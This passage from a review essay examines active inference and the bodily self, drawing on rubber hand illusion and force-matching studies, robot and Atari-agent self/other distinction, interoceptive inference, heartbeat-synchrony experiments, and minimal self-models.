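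Active inference goes beyond a Bayesian model of perception because the robots also act to reduce the same free energy. When the estimate settles at 4.8 cm, the joint sensors still register 0. The robot can remove this mismatch by moving its arm toward the picture, and if nothing stops it, the arm will end up at 6 cm, where all the signals match. If people work in the same way, someone in the rubber hand illusion should tend to push the hidden hand toward the rubber one. Chancel and colleagues' model makes no prediction about this, so measuring small forces from the hidden hand would distinguish the theories better than another questionnaire. The usual procedure makes these forces harder to detect. Samad and colleagues, for example, told participants to keep still and excluded three for moving their hands too much.

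## Sense of agency and telling one's own movements from others'

Active inference treats every movement as the fulfillment of a prediction, so it predicts that someone in the rubber hand illusion should push the hidden hand toward the rubber one. It also implies that movements start from false predictions. Someone about to lift an arm predicts the feeling of a raised arm while signals from the joints and muscles still indicate a lowered one. The theory's solution to this conflict is also its explanation of why people can't tickle themselves, and it bears on how they know that they moved the arm themselves.

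### Moving by predicting

Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how the spinal cord could turn a prediction into a movement. A motor neuron receives a prediction of the muscle's length from the brain and a signal of its actual length from the muscle. One input excites the neuron and the other inhibits it, so its activity depends on the difference, and the muscle contracts until the two match. Precision acts as the gain of this reflex, or how strongly the muscle responds to an error of a given size. Damage to the pathway from the cortex, for example after a stroke, can make reflexes overly brisk, which Parr and colleagues interpret as excessive gain.

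In many engineering theories of movement, the brain has a second model that works backward from a goal to the commands that would achieve it. Active inference doesn't need one, because reflexes do that job. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) supports this view with anatomical evidence that the fibers running down from the motor cortex have much in common with the connections that carry predictions down to lower visual areas.

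But the brain could also remove the error by accepting that the arm is still and dropping the prediction, and then nothing would happen. Suppose a hand lies at 0 cm and the brain predicts it at 10 cm, with a precision of 1. The evidence that the hand hasn't moved has a precision of either 4 or 1/4. Precision weighting gives these estimates of the hand's position:

```
full precision:     (10 × 1 + 0 × 4)   / (1 + 4)   = 2 cm
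reduced precision:  (10 × 1 + 0 × 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 8 cm
```

If reflexes bring the hand to the estimated position and the brain then updates its estimate, each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance in the first case and four fifths in the second. After two rounds, the hand has moved 3.6 cm in the first case and 9.6 cm in the second. It would eventually reach 10 cm in both cases, but if the evidence against a brief prediction is precise, the prediction will end before the hand has moved far.

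In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) simulated an agent that briefly predicted it was producing a force. The agent produced the force when it sharply reduced the precision of its sensory evidence, but when it reduced the precision too little, it inferred that nothing was happening and hardly moved. Since active inference equates attention with raising precision, Brown and colleagues link this result to athletes who choke when they think about a well-practiced movement. In *(Dis-)Attending to the Body*, Limanowski gives the example of Steve Blass, a baseball pitcher who suddenly lost the ability to throw accurately.

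The brain can't reduce precision everywhere, because reflexes respond only to prediction errors that are given weight. In Limanowski's account, errors in the spinal cord stay precise while the signals sent up to the brain lose precision. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* suggests this difference may also matter for the illusion, which depends on how precise proprioception is relative to vision.

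### Why one's own touch feels weaker

Sensory attenuation is the weaker perception of sensations that people produce themselves. Researchers often measure it with a force-matching task, which Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) modeled in detail in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*. A motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force by either pressing on the lever with the right index finger or moving a slider that controls the motor. People are fairly accurate with the slider but press too hard with the finger. In a dataset from 121 people, the force applied with the finger was on average 1.61 times the force applied with the slider. Someone who set the slider to 2 N would press with about 3.2 N, so a force feels 38% weaker when people produce it by pressing.

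The usual explanation is the comparator account. When the brain sends a motor command, it keeps a copy. A forward model uses this copy and the body's current state to predict how the movement should feel. The brain compares this prediction with the actual sensation and cancels the part that matches. Many researchers think the same comparison produces the sense of agency, with a match indicating that the person caused the sensation and a mismatch pointing to an outside cause.

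Active inference has no separate motor command to copy. Brown and colleagues argue that self-produced touch feels weaker as a side effect of reducing sensory precision so that movement can begin. Lower precision makes a sensation more uncertain but not necessarily weaker, so they also assume that people report the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the force. If the brain estimates an outside force of 2 N with a standard deviation of 0.2 N, the lower end is about 1.7 N. If the standard deviation rises to 0.5 N when people press on themselves, they have to press with about 2.5 N to reach the same lower end.

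With this assumption, the simulation's results closely resembled those of published force-matching experiments. Valè and colleagues call the assumption ad hoc and say it conflicts with Bayesian models of perception. In most such models, uncertainty pulls an estimate toward what the person expects, which may be higher or lower than the true value. They also point out that the simulation reversed the task by matching an outside force to an earlier self-produced one.

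### Where the two accounts differ

Brown and colleagues' best argument against the comparator is that people are also less sensitive to an experimenter's touches when they move, and even up to 400 ms before they start moving. A copy of the motor command couldn't predict them, but if the brain reduces the precision of touch in general, those touches should feel weaker too.

Defenders of the comparator attribute this to gating, a separate process that dulls touch on a moving limb whatever causes the touch. According to Valè and colleagues, experiments have clearly demonstrated gating in moving body parts but not in passive ones. In the force-matching task, touch feels weaker on the passive finger.

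In *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, Job and Kilteni (2023) tested what the passive finger's loss of feeling depends on. In each of three experiments, 30 people compared a 2 N tap on the left index finger with a later tap of between 1 and 3 N. In the first experiment, participants triggered the first tap by bringing the right index finger down toward the left one. In one condition the right finger hit a sensor just above the left finger, and in the other it stopped in the air. The tap felt weaker than one that arrived while both hands were still, but only when the right finger hit the sensor.

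An earlier study reported that touch feels stronger when the moving finger makes no contact. In their second experiment, Job and Kilteni traced this result to the comparison condition, in which people had just stopped themselves from moving. Stopping a planned movement made touch feel weaker, so touch during a movement seemed stronger by comparison.

In the third experiment, participants struck the sensor on 80% of trials. On the rest, a platform withdrew the sensor without their knowledge, so the finger missed. The tap on the left finger still felt weaker than normal, though the attenuation was about a third smaller than with contact. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, had also found attenuation after unexpected misses. They concluded that the brain weakens the touch in advance instead of reinterpreting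 it afterward.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attenuation exists to let movement begin. Participants made similar movements whether or not they expected contact, so a general reduction in the precision of touch should have made the tap on the left finger feel weaker in both cases, and a reduction limited to the moving hand should have done so in neither. Attenuation depended on whether people expected to touch themselves, as the comparator account predicts. Job and Kilteni also cite evidence that merely imagining the movement can weaken touch.

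Valè and colleagues also tested whether attenuation varies from trial to trial, as it should if the brain uses a noisy prediction to weaken touch. In that case, directly applied forces should vary more than slider forces of the same average size, and they did in every dataset. A model in which the brain divides the sensation by some factor also fitted better than one in which it subtracts a fixed amount, which suggests that the brain predicts how strong the touch will be, not just that it will happen. In another experiment, the motor pressed on the passive finger with a force half, equal to or double that of the right finger. The attenuation factors were almost the same (1.18, 1.20 and 1.19), so attenuation seems to depend on the predicted force on the passive finger, not the effort of the active one.

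Greater variability doesn't rule out a loss of precision, and Brown and colleagues don't specify how variable responses should be. A loss of precision should make it harder to tell two forces apart. In Job and Kilteni's data, self-touch had no clear effect on this ability in the first experiment but worsened it in the other two. A noisy prediction could also worsen it. One problem for the comparator account is that, in a study of sound cited by Brown and colleagues, the predictability of a self-produced tone made no difference to attenuation.

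### A network that learns to attenuate

A supporter of active inference could reply that the brain learns when to reduce its response to touch. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that learns something like this. Its controller was a recurrent neural network, whose activity depends on its own past activity. One sensory area processed the robot's three joint angles and another processed the position of a red object. An association area connected them, and an executive area above it represented the overall situation.

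The object moved with the robot's hand in half of the training sequences and independently in the other half. The robot made the same 24 movements in both halves, so its movements alone couldn't explain a difference between them. By minimizing variational free energy, the network learned to reproduce the sequences and learned how precise the prior beliefs in its sensory and association areas should be from moment to moment.

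The researchers trained ten networks with different starting weights and gave each one eight test trials. Activity in the sensory areas changed less while the object followed the hand than while it moved independently (p = 0.008). When the object stopped following the hand, activity in the executive area jumped to a new level and the sensory areas began to respond more. Early in training, the sensory areas' responses grew as the network learned to reproduce the sequences, and the attenuation appeared later.

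The robot attenuates sensation when its hand and the object move together because one cause can then explain both sensations, and the association area can represent that cause. This leaves the sensory areas little to infer, so their priors become very precise and prediction errors barely change them. When the object moves independently, the sensory areas have to track separate causes. This explanation differs from Brown and colleagues' because the robot moves in both situations but attenuates in only one. However, a conventional motor controller carried out the predicted movements, so the simulation couldn't test whether a body that relies on reflexes needs attenuation to move.

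Minimizing free energy didn't guarantee attenuation either. Attenuation was weaker in networks with neurons missing from the association or executive area. Changing how strongly priors counted in particular areas also kept it from developing properly, even though some of the networks changed this way reproduced the training data more accurately than the original ones. Valè and colleagues note that this kind of simulation doesn't model how strong a touch feels.

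Idei and colleagues connect their result to the way attenuation increases with age. In Valè and colleagues' analysis, the attenuation factor was 1.45 for a group with an average age of 31 and 1.97 for a group with an average age of 75. This is weak evidence for learning, since a 31-year-old has already had plenty of practice touching their own body.

### A robot in front of a mirror

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) built a robot that had to decide whether a moving arm in view was its own. They replaced the question "is that me?" with "did I generate those sensor values?", which a robot can answer without knowing what it looks like.

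Before facing a mirror, the robot, a humanoid with a camera and a seven-joint arm, learned what kind of motion in the camera image goes with moving its arm left or right. The researchers then put it in front of a mirror, where it waved at irregular intervals and, in about ten seconds, trained a second network to predict where the moving hand would appear for each set of joint angles. If nothing in view moved in step with the arm, the robot had nothing to learn from and its prediction errors stayed large.

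After this training, the robot added up evidence at each moment:

```
evidence ← evidence + ln p(seen position | joint angles)
                    + ln p(seen motion goes with own movement)
```

With Gaussian noise, a hand that appears half a standard deviation from its predicted position lowers the total by 0.125 nats compared with a perfect match. A hand that appears three standard deviations away lowers it by 4.5 nats, 36 times as much. The robot converted the total into a smoothed score for the probability that it was looking at itself.

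The robot recognized itself in a mirror in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. In another 100 trials, it faced a similar robot that made the same movements at different times, and it never mistook that robot for itself. It also did not mistake a person who tried to copy it for itself. Sometimes the other agent's hand distorted the robot's estimate of its own posture, and the robot then moved as if it were imitating the other agent.

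The algorithm could follow only one moving object and used neither appearance nor touch. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that their robot couldn't pass the mirror-mark test, which other models address more directly.

### Is the self whatever one can predict and control?

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, make a general principle out of this approach. Citing Apps and Tsakiris, they argue that one's own body is the most predictable part of the observable world and therefore the most controllable. Their program, MARTI-5, learns to play the Atari games Pong and Breakout from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Nobody tells it which byte represents its paddle. For the bytes that change most, it calculates how much its last action helps to predict the next value:

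```
PMI = log2 [ P(next value | current value, last action) / P(next value | current value) ]
```

MARTI-5 treats a byte as part of itself if the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between its action and the byte's next value averages at least 1 bit, meaning that knowing the action roughly doubles the probability of that value. For instance, if knowing the action raises the probability of its own paddle's next position from 0.3 to 0.9, the PMI is 1.58 bits. The opponent's paddle should have a PMI close to zero.

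This test measures control, so a clock on the screen would score zero even though it is perfectly predictable, because the player's actions don't affect it. A body that is too predictable would also fail. If a paddle stayed still nine times out of ten and otherwise moved one step left or right, knowing the player's action could add at most 0.57 bits of information about its movement on average.

After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 scored 50 points at Breakout, compared with 31 for an average human. It lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, while humans lost by only 3. These results, reported by Pivovarov and Shumsky, contradict their claim that MARTI-5 beats average human performance at both games. An earlier version that couldn't identify its paddle lost at Pong by 15.8 points, which suggests that finding the paddle may help. Pivovarov and Shumsky describe telling self from world as necessary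 but not sufficient for self-awareness.

Control can't define the whole bodily self, because Abdulkarim and colleagues' participants still felt that the wooden hand was theirs during passive movement, when the experimenter did the lifting. Attenuation of touch, by contrast, depends on acting. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, report that touch doesn't feel weaker when someone else moves a person's right hand onto the person's left hand. Control therefore looks like a better guide to agency than to ownership.

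Tools raise the opposite problem, because people control them but don't usually treat them as part of their body. For example, when people use the slider in the force-matching task to control the force on their own finger, they could in principle predict that force, but they don't attenuate it. An object in between isn't enough to prevent attenuation, since Job and Kilteni's participants pressed on their left finger through a rigid sensor and still felt the tap less. Valè and colleagues suggest that the slider's link between action and touch is too unfamiliar, and that attenuation might develop with long practice. If so, the boundary would depend on what someone has learned about self-touch as well as on what they can control now.

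Lanillos and colleagues expect that their robot would mistake a perfectly synchronized imitator for itself. They say people would likewise feel agency over an arm that always moved in time with their commands. Real imitators lag a little, and in the robot's calculation even a small delay counted as evidence that the movement was not its own.

According to Limanowski, the brain uses the same model for its own actions and other people's, and the balance of precision determines whose action it infers. To act, the brain reduces the precision of the sensory evidence that the body is still. To watch someone else, it reduces the precision of its proprioceptive predictions so that the observer doesn't copy the movement. It isn't clear how this works when someone moves while watching an imitator, because the brain would have to make both reductions at once.

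Self-recognition can't depend on timing alone, because people can recognize themselves in delayed video. If a hand moves at 20 cm per second and the video lags by half a second, the image is 10 cm behind. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, each observation would give the robot 12.5 nats of evidence against the image being its own, and it would quickly reject it. Adults can still recognize their face and clothes, and they may know about the delay. Delay affects their sense of agency more, and a half-second delay disrupted it in Abdulkarim and colleagues' experiment. But people can adapt to delays. Valè and colleagues cite experiments in which attenuation adjusted to a lag between pressing and feeling the touch. Infants can detect whether a video matches their own movements, which raises the separate question of how this ability develops.

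People with delusions of control, a symptom of schizophrenia, feel that someone else is controlling their actions. The comparator account says this happens because they predict the results of their own motor commands poorly. Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that doesn't attenuate sensory input and compensates with overly precise beliefs about its intended movement. The agent judged forces accurately, but it also inferred that something was pushing back against its finger. It inferred this to explain the precise prediction errors that drove its movement.

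Both accounts can explain why people with schizophrenia do better at force matching. In Valè and colleagues' analysis, 19 patients attenuated their own touch by about 27%, compared with 41% for 19 healthy people, although the 95% interval for the difference in attenuation factors only just excluded zero. The comparison didn't separate patients with delusions of control from those without. The simulated delusion also differs from the clinical one because the agent infers a force that opposes its movement rather than one that produces it.

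These delusions are difficult for any theory that equates the self with what a person controls, because patients can carry out an action and still feel that someone else is responsible for it. Limanowski describes a similar problem in functional movement disorders, in which patients' movements depend on the same attention as voluntary ones but feel involuntary. Active inference attributes this to overly confident beliefs at a level below the one that represents intentions. Limanowski finds the theory convincing about how attention helps or hinders movement, but thinks it has yet to explain why people consciously feel that they willed some of their actions.

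## Sensing the inside of the body as a basis for the self

In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel within seconds that a rubber hand is theirs, but they still feel like themselves. If the sense of which hand is one's own can change this easily, something else may keep the basic experience of being a body stable. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris, the psychologist who co-wrote *The free-energy self*, think this stability comes from how the brain regulates the inside of the body.

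Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, propose that the brain predicts the body's internal state to keep it within survivable limits, and that the experience of being a body arises from these predictions. They call this process instrumental interoceptive inference because the brain uses the predictions to control the body's state. Their title alludes to Descartes, who regarded animals as machines without rational minds. In Nautilus' *We Are Beast Machines*, Seth argues instead that "we are conscious selves precisely because we are beast machines."

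### Acting before blood sugar falls

Homeostasis is the return of a bodily quantity to a set point after a disturbance. In allostasis, the brain predicts the disturbance and responds beforehand. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* places the two on a continuum. The body holds blood oxygen within tight limits whatever the person is doing, whereas blood pressure has to vary with the circumstances. *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference* gives glucose and heart rate as examples of what the brain could predict from innate or learned knowledge.

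In an example with invented numbers, a runner's blood sugar starts at its preferred level of 5 mmol per liter, and running lowers it by 2 mmol per liter each hour. Eating or releasing sugar from the liver stops the fall, but only after half an hour. If the preferred prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol per liter, a shortfall of d adds ½(d / 0.5)² nats of surprise.

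| When the response begins | Lowest level (mmol per liter) | Added surprise at that level (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| When blood sugar reaches 4 | 3 | 8 |
| At the start of the run | 4 | 2 |
| Half an hour before the run | 5 | 0 |

Half an hour before the run, blood sugar is normal and there is no error to correct, so the response has to come from a forecast. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) describe how this could work. The brain's predictions about the organs act as set points for the autonomic reflexes, which control involuntary functions. If the brain predicts a level of 6 when the actual level is 5, the reflexes release sugar to raise it to 6. The prediction is false when the brain makes it, like the prediction that starts an arm movement.

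### From regulation to selfhood

The argument that this kind of prediction makes a self has four premises:

1. Regulating a body requires a model of that body.
2. The brain uses the model for control, not to build up an accurate picture.
3. People feel the model's contents instead of observing them.
4. This feeling is the core of selfhood.

In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, Seth supports the need for a model by citing a 1970 theorem of the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But the theorem defines "model" so broadly that a list pairing each blood sugar level with a dose of insulin would qualify, though it contains no probabilities and makes no forecasts. The runner does need a forecast, but a learned association could supply it if putting on running shoes had come to trigger the release of sugar.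 A generative model becomes more useful when circumstances combine in new ways, such as a run in hot weather after a missed lunch, because no list could cover every combination. The need for a generative model is therefore plausible for flexible regulation and doubtful for simple reflexes. *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control*, which Seth wrote with Alec Tschantz, Giovanni Pezzulo and others, assigns a different generative model to each form of control.

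It seems right to put control before accuracy, since an organism gains nothing from knowing its exact blood sugar level if it can't do anything about it. But the two are hard to separate, because a brain that mistook a level of 3 for a level of 5 would let the runner collapse. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* quotes a description of allostatic predictions as dependent on "accurate inference about current bodily states". Active inference also treats vision as serving action, so usefulness for control can't by itself explain why hunger feels so different from the sight of a cup.

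The premise about feeling has to explain the difference between hunger and the cup. People looking at a cup expect its shape to change as they walk around it, and it looks like a solid object partly because of those expectations. Hunger has no far side and does not seem like an object. Seth and Tsakiris attribute this to the purpose of interoceptive predictions, which is to regulate the body. Their explanation suits tiredness or a low mood better than a toothache, which has a definite location and which people can attend to much as they attend to a noise. A more serious problem is that people never feel most of this regulation, including the adjustments to blood pressure that keep them from fainting when they stand up.

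Seth and Tsakiris point to the stability of selfhood over time. The body has to keep its internal state within a narrow range, so predictions about that state change much less than predictions about what a person will see next. Seth also notes, in an interview for the MIND Foundation's *Did consciousness arise to keep the body alive?*, that people with severe memory loss can lose much of their life story while other aspects of selfhood stay more or less intact. But a stable quantity need not produce a feeling of stability. Blood oxygen, for example, is among the steadiest quantities in the body, and people ordinarily don't feel it.

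Some clinical evidence favors the premise. People with Cotard delusion believe that they are dead or do not exist. Gerrans (2023) attributes the feeling behind many typical cases to a pervasive failure to regulate basic functions such as sleep, arousal and appetite. This failure is only the first factor in Gerrans's explanation, and it can't produce the delusion alone, because many people with disturbed sleep and appetite don't doubt that they exist.

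Other people report losing their sense of self while their bodies continue to regulate themselves normally. *Consciousness in active inference* discusses psychedelic drugs, which can cause ego-dissolution, the experience of having no self. *Selfless Minds, Unlimited Bodies?* considers similar reports from meditators and argues that the bodily self hasn't disappeared, because the brain has turned down bodily signals but still processes them in the background. That may be true, but it makes the premise difficult to test. If reports of a bodily self support the theory and reports of its absence don't count against it, other evidence is needed. For example, it would count against the premise if the brain gave bodily signals as much weight as usual while people reported having no self.

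### Why people feel only some of this regulation

In *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), Ignacio Cea points out that the brain keeps making anticipatory adjustments during dreamless sleep, when there is no experience of being a body. Instrumental interoceptive inference therefore can't be sufficient for that experience. Cea divides this inference into conscious and unconscious forms and suggests two things that the conscious form might add.

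The brain can adjust precision in real time to suit the context. A runner near the finish line, for example, might stop noticing hunger for a few minutes. In the blood sugar example, doubling the standard deviation would reduce the surprise from a shortfall of 1 mmol per liter from 2 nats to half a nat.

The other is a self-model with temporal and counterfactual depth, meaning that it covers the future and things that might not happen. With such a model, the runner can compare how an hour's running would feel with and without a snack beforehand. A sleeping body keeps its blood sugar steady without making such a comparison. Cea connects conscious interoceptive inference with basic future-oriented behavior, and the unconscious form with more rigid self-regulation.

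The proposal is specific enough to test. If recordings showed that the brain adjusted the precision of heartbeat signals from moment to moment in dreamless sleep, much as it does in waking life, then adjustable precision could not be what separates felt from unfelt regulation. The proposal's weakness is that neither adjustable precision nor deep models are specific to the inside of the body. People also adjust the precision of what they see and hear, and they use deep models to plan a journey. If these abilities make the difference between felt and unfelt regulation, they explain much of what Seth and Tsakiris attributed to regulation itself. Regulation might then explain why the basic feeling of selfhood is about the body, but not why there is a feeling at all.

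### Bodies that flash with the heartbeat

Most experiments on interoception and the self use the heart, because its beats are easy to record. In *Turning Body and Self Inside Out*, Aspell, Heydrich and colleagues (2013) had 17 people stand with their backs to a camera and watch the live video in a headset, so they seemed to see their own body from behind, 2 m in front of them. For about six minutes, an outline around this virtual body flashed either in or out of time with their heartbeat. The researchers didn't tell the participants that the flashing was connected to their heartbeat.

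Participants rated their agreement that the virtual body felt like their own on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.88 with synchronous flashes and −0.12 with asynchronous ones. When the headset showed a body-sized rectangular object instead, the averages were −2.29 and −2.41, respectively. The experimenters then guided participants 1.5 m backward with their eyes closed and asked them to return to where they had started. On average, participants overshot that point by 10.0 cm toward the virtual body after synchronous flashes and stopped 1.0 cm short of it after asynchronous ones. They also tended to judge vibrations on their backs as closer to the virtual body than they were when the flashes were synchronous.

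The statistical support is modest. The distances people walked had standard deviations of more than 20 cm, Aspell and colleagues used one-tailed tests for the ratings, and the interaction behind the questionnaire result had a p-value of 0.053. In one respect, however, this is better evidence than the ordinary rubber hand illusion provides, because participants probably found it harder to produce an experience to suit the experimenter's hypothesis. That is hard to do without noticing what the experimenter is changing, and participants disagreed, on average, that the flashing outline seemed to be their heartbeat. Synchrony made no significant difference to that answer.

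Suzuki and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result with a virtual hand in *Multisensory integration across exteroceptive and interoceptive domains*. Participants had a stronger sense of owning the hand, on both the questionnaire and the physical measure, when it pulsed in time with their heartbeat.

Later results are less consistent. Vabba, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *The Vagus Nerve as a Gateway to Body Ownership*, used a virtual hand that appeared 19 cm from the real one. It flashed red for two minutes, either at each heartbeat or half a second later. In the sessions with sham nerve stimulation, the closest match to Suzuki and colleagues' original experiment, synchronous flashes increased proprioceptive drift but hardly affected ownership. Ownership ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 4.82 with synchronous flashes and 4.74 with delayed ones, compared with 5.30 and 4.22 for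 synchronous and delayed brush strokes. The ratings for flashes had little room to rise, perhaps because the virtual hand had copied participants' movements before each trial.

*With hand on heart* (2024), a preregistered study, tested 42 people who felt taps on a finger either at each heartbeat or between heartbeats, while a rubber hand received taps in or out of step with their own. Matching the taps on the two hands produced the usual illusion that the rubber hand was part of the body, but matching the taps to the heart made no significant difference to how strongly people felt this. An earlier study of faces, *Not That Heart-Stopping After All* (2016), likewise found that flashes in time with the heart did not make people attribute a face to themselves more often.

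Some of these null results may have occurred because a tap that always comes between two beats, or a flash that always comes half a second after one, is just as predictable from the heartbeat as one that coincides with it. People can adapt to a constant delay between an action and its result, so they might also adapt to a constant delay after a heartbeat. Flashes at a rate unrelated to the heart would be a better comparison.

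Even the positive results provide only indirect support for Seth and Tsakiris. The results suggest that the brain can use the heartbeat as evidence about which body is its own, as it does the timing of brush strokes. Causal inference would predict this for any signal that comes reliably from one's own body, whether or not the brain regulates it. The flashing did not change how well participants' bodies regulated themselves.

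### Counting heartbeats

Another line of evidence concerns differences between people. If interoception anchors the self, those who perceive their heartbeat well should be harder to fool with a rubber hand. Tsakiris, Tajadura-Jiménez and Costantini (2011), in *Just a heartbeat away from one's body*, tested this in 46 women, who silently counted their heartbeats over four intervals without taking their pulse. The score for each interval was:

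```
score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats
```

The researchers split the group at the median heartbeat score. After synchronous stroking, the felt position of the hand drifted 1.98 cm toward the rubber hand in the women with low scores and 0.11 cm in those with high scores. Heartbeat scores explained 12% of the variance in the extra drift that synchrony produced, and 6% of the variance in how strongly the women agreed that the rubber hand was their own. The average of all eight questionnaire items didn't differ between the groups. The low scorers' hands also cooled slightly more, but *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* (2021) found no reliable bodily sign of the illusion.

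The link between heartbeat counting and the illusion has not held up. Horváth, Ferentzi and colleagues (2020), in *Proprioception but not cardiac interoception is related to the rubber hand illusion*, based their sample size on Tsakiris and colleagues' effect and found no relationship in 60 students. Students who judged the angle of their elbow more consistently were less prone to the illusion, as precision weighting predicts, although this showed mainly in feelings of losing the real hand after asynchronous strokes. Horváth and colleagues report that Crucianelli and colleagues, in *Interoceptive ingredients of body ownership*, also failed to replicate the link. Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida (2024), in *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*, found no difference between good and poor counters among the 20 people they tested with the standard procedure.

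Yamagata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony*, checked 93 articles that cited the original study and found no rigorous replication of its ownership result. They also tested 50 new participants and reanalyzed data from 58 of Horváth and colleagues' students. Heartbeat scores explained 1% of the variance in how much synchrony increased ownership in the new data and 2% in the reanalyzed data. In both datasets, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction to the one Tsakiris and colleagues reported. However, the 95% intervals for the variance explained reached 10% and 25%, so neither dataset rules out a link as weak as the original 6%. The illusion was also weak in the new experiment, where only 12 of the 50 participants clearly experienced it.

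Suzuki and colleagues found that people more sensitive to their heartbeat experienced a stronger illusion when a virtual hand pulsed in time with their heart. This doesn't necessarily contradict reports that such people experience a weaker rubber hand illusion. A precise heartbeat signal gives no support to the rubber hand, but it would make the virtual hand's match with the heart more convincing. This explanation would be more persuasive if greater sensitivity reliably went with a weaker rubber hand illusion.

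Part of the problem may be the counting task. Suppose two people's hearts each beat 75 times in a minute. One feels no beats but guesses 70, knowing roughly how fast hearts beat, and scores 0.93. The other feels half the beats, reports only those, and scores about 0.5. In Tsakiris and colleagues' study, the guesser would have been among the good perceivers, whose average was 0.81, and the other person among the poor ones, whose average was 0.49. Repeating the task would not reveal the guessing, because people's beliefs about their heart rate are fairly stable. Horváth and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by telling participants to count only the beats they felt and not to estimate.

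Other measures also have problems. In the version of the heartbeat detection task that Vabba and colleagues used, people judged over 20 trials whether tones were in time with their heart. Someone guessing at random would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so the task separates people only roughly. Questionnaires ask how often people notice sensations such as a dry mouth or a full stomach. Among the 40 people in Kaneno and colleagues' two experiments, the answers correlated at only 0.17 with counting accuracy. It isn't obvious that any of these abilities matters to Seth and Tsakiris's account, since a person's brain can regulate their heart very well even if they can't count the beats.

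### Stimulating the vagus nerve

Researchers who change the signals between body and brain don't need to measure how well people perceive those signals. The vagus nerve carries many of them, and one of its branches reaches part of the outer ear. Vabba and colleagues stimulated this branch in 27 people. In a separate session, they stimulated the earlobe, which the vagus nerve doesn't supply, as a sham treatment. Average heart rate fell from 74.5 to 71.5 beats per minute during the real stimulation and did not change significantly during the sham.

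Synchrony increased proprioceptive drift for both brush strokes and heartbeat flashes with sham stimulation, but made no significant difference for either with real stimulation. Vabba and colleagues suggest that the stimulation made people more attuned to their real bodies and so less susceptible to the illusion. They had also expected a clearer heartbeat signal to strengthen the illusion when the hand flashed in time with the heart, but it didn't. The change in the illusion was not significantly related to the change in heart rate or, after correction for multiple tests, to performance on the heartbeat tasks. They conclude that the stimulation probably affected how the brain combines vision, touch and proprioception in general, rather than how it processes the heartbeat.

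## From a model of the body to awareness of oneself

A brain can use a model of the body to regulate a heartbeat and locate a hand. People also have a sense of being someone, and they can reflect on who they are. Researchers who apply the free energy principle to the self often use the same vocabulary for a cell that keeps itself alive and a person who wonders what they are like. Their accounts therefore depend largely on how they explain the step from self-maintenance to self-reflection.

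### What counts as a self-model

Imagine a robot 10 m from its charger with enough battery to travel 12 m. An unfamiliar object lies 3 m away in the opposite direction. Inspecting the object and then going to the charger would take 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 m, so the robot would stop 4 m short. To predict this, it needs a generative model with hidden states for itself as well as for the room:

```
p(o, b, w | a) = p(o | b, w) × p(b, w | a)
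```

Here a is an action, o is what the robot would observe after it, b is the robot's own states (such as its position and charge), and w is everything else. The self-model is the part that involves b. It describes how actions change the robot's states and how those states affect what it observes. An engineer could check that the robot contains such a model by, for example, changing its estimate of its charge to "full". The robot would then set off toward the object and get stranded.

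The claim that someone can describe a system's organization as a model is much weaker. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025) describe a simple magnet this way in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*. The magnet is a grid of atoms that each point up or down. Their alignment depends on the temperature, so it carries information about whether there are heat sources nearby, and a physicist can write it down as a belief about the surroundings. But the magnet has no estimate of itself that an engineer could change. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel call the free energy principle a tautology in the sense that a system that stays near its characteristic states looks as if it is minimizing free energy.

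Saying that a system is aware of itself is a further claim, and the term "self-evidencing" makes these claims easy to confuse. Hohwy, in *Conscious self-evidencing*, traces the term to the philosophy of science, where it applies to a hypothesis that explains the evidence supporting it. For example, a burglary explains a broken window, which is also the evidence for the burglary. Under the free energy principle, the hypothesis is the system's own model, and the system gathers evidence for that model by keeping its surprise low.

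The "self" in "self-evidencing" is therefore the whole model, which may have no part that represents the system. For example, the sticker model in the first section has a hidden state for the sticker but none for the agent. *A tale of two densities* argues that researchers have systematically misrepresented generative models by conflating active inference with brain-centered theories such as predictive coding.

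### The minimal self as a model of the body

In *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, Limanowski and Blankenburg argue that the brain does contain a distinct model of itself, and that this model produces the minimal self. Like Apps and Tsakiris, they start from the way the body affects several senses at once, and they add that the body is the only object that constantly sends signals from the inside. The simplest explanation for all these related signals is that they have a single cause.

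Limanowski and Blankenburg place this single cause at the top of a hierarchy. Aspects of selfhood such as agency and the first-person perspective are below it, and the separate senses are below those. Lower levels make more specific predictions over shorter periods. To support keeping the aspects separate, they cite neurological patients who see their own body from outside. These patients can feel that they are in one place while seeming to see from another, but their basic sense of being a self appears normal.

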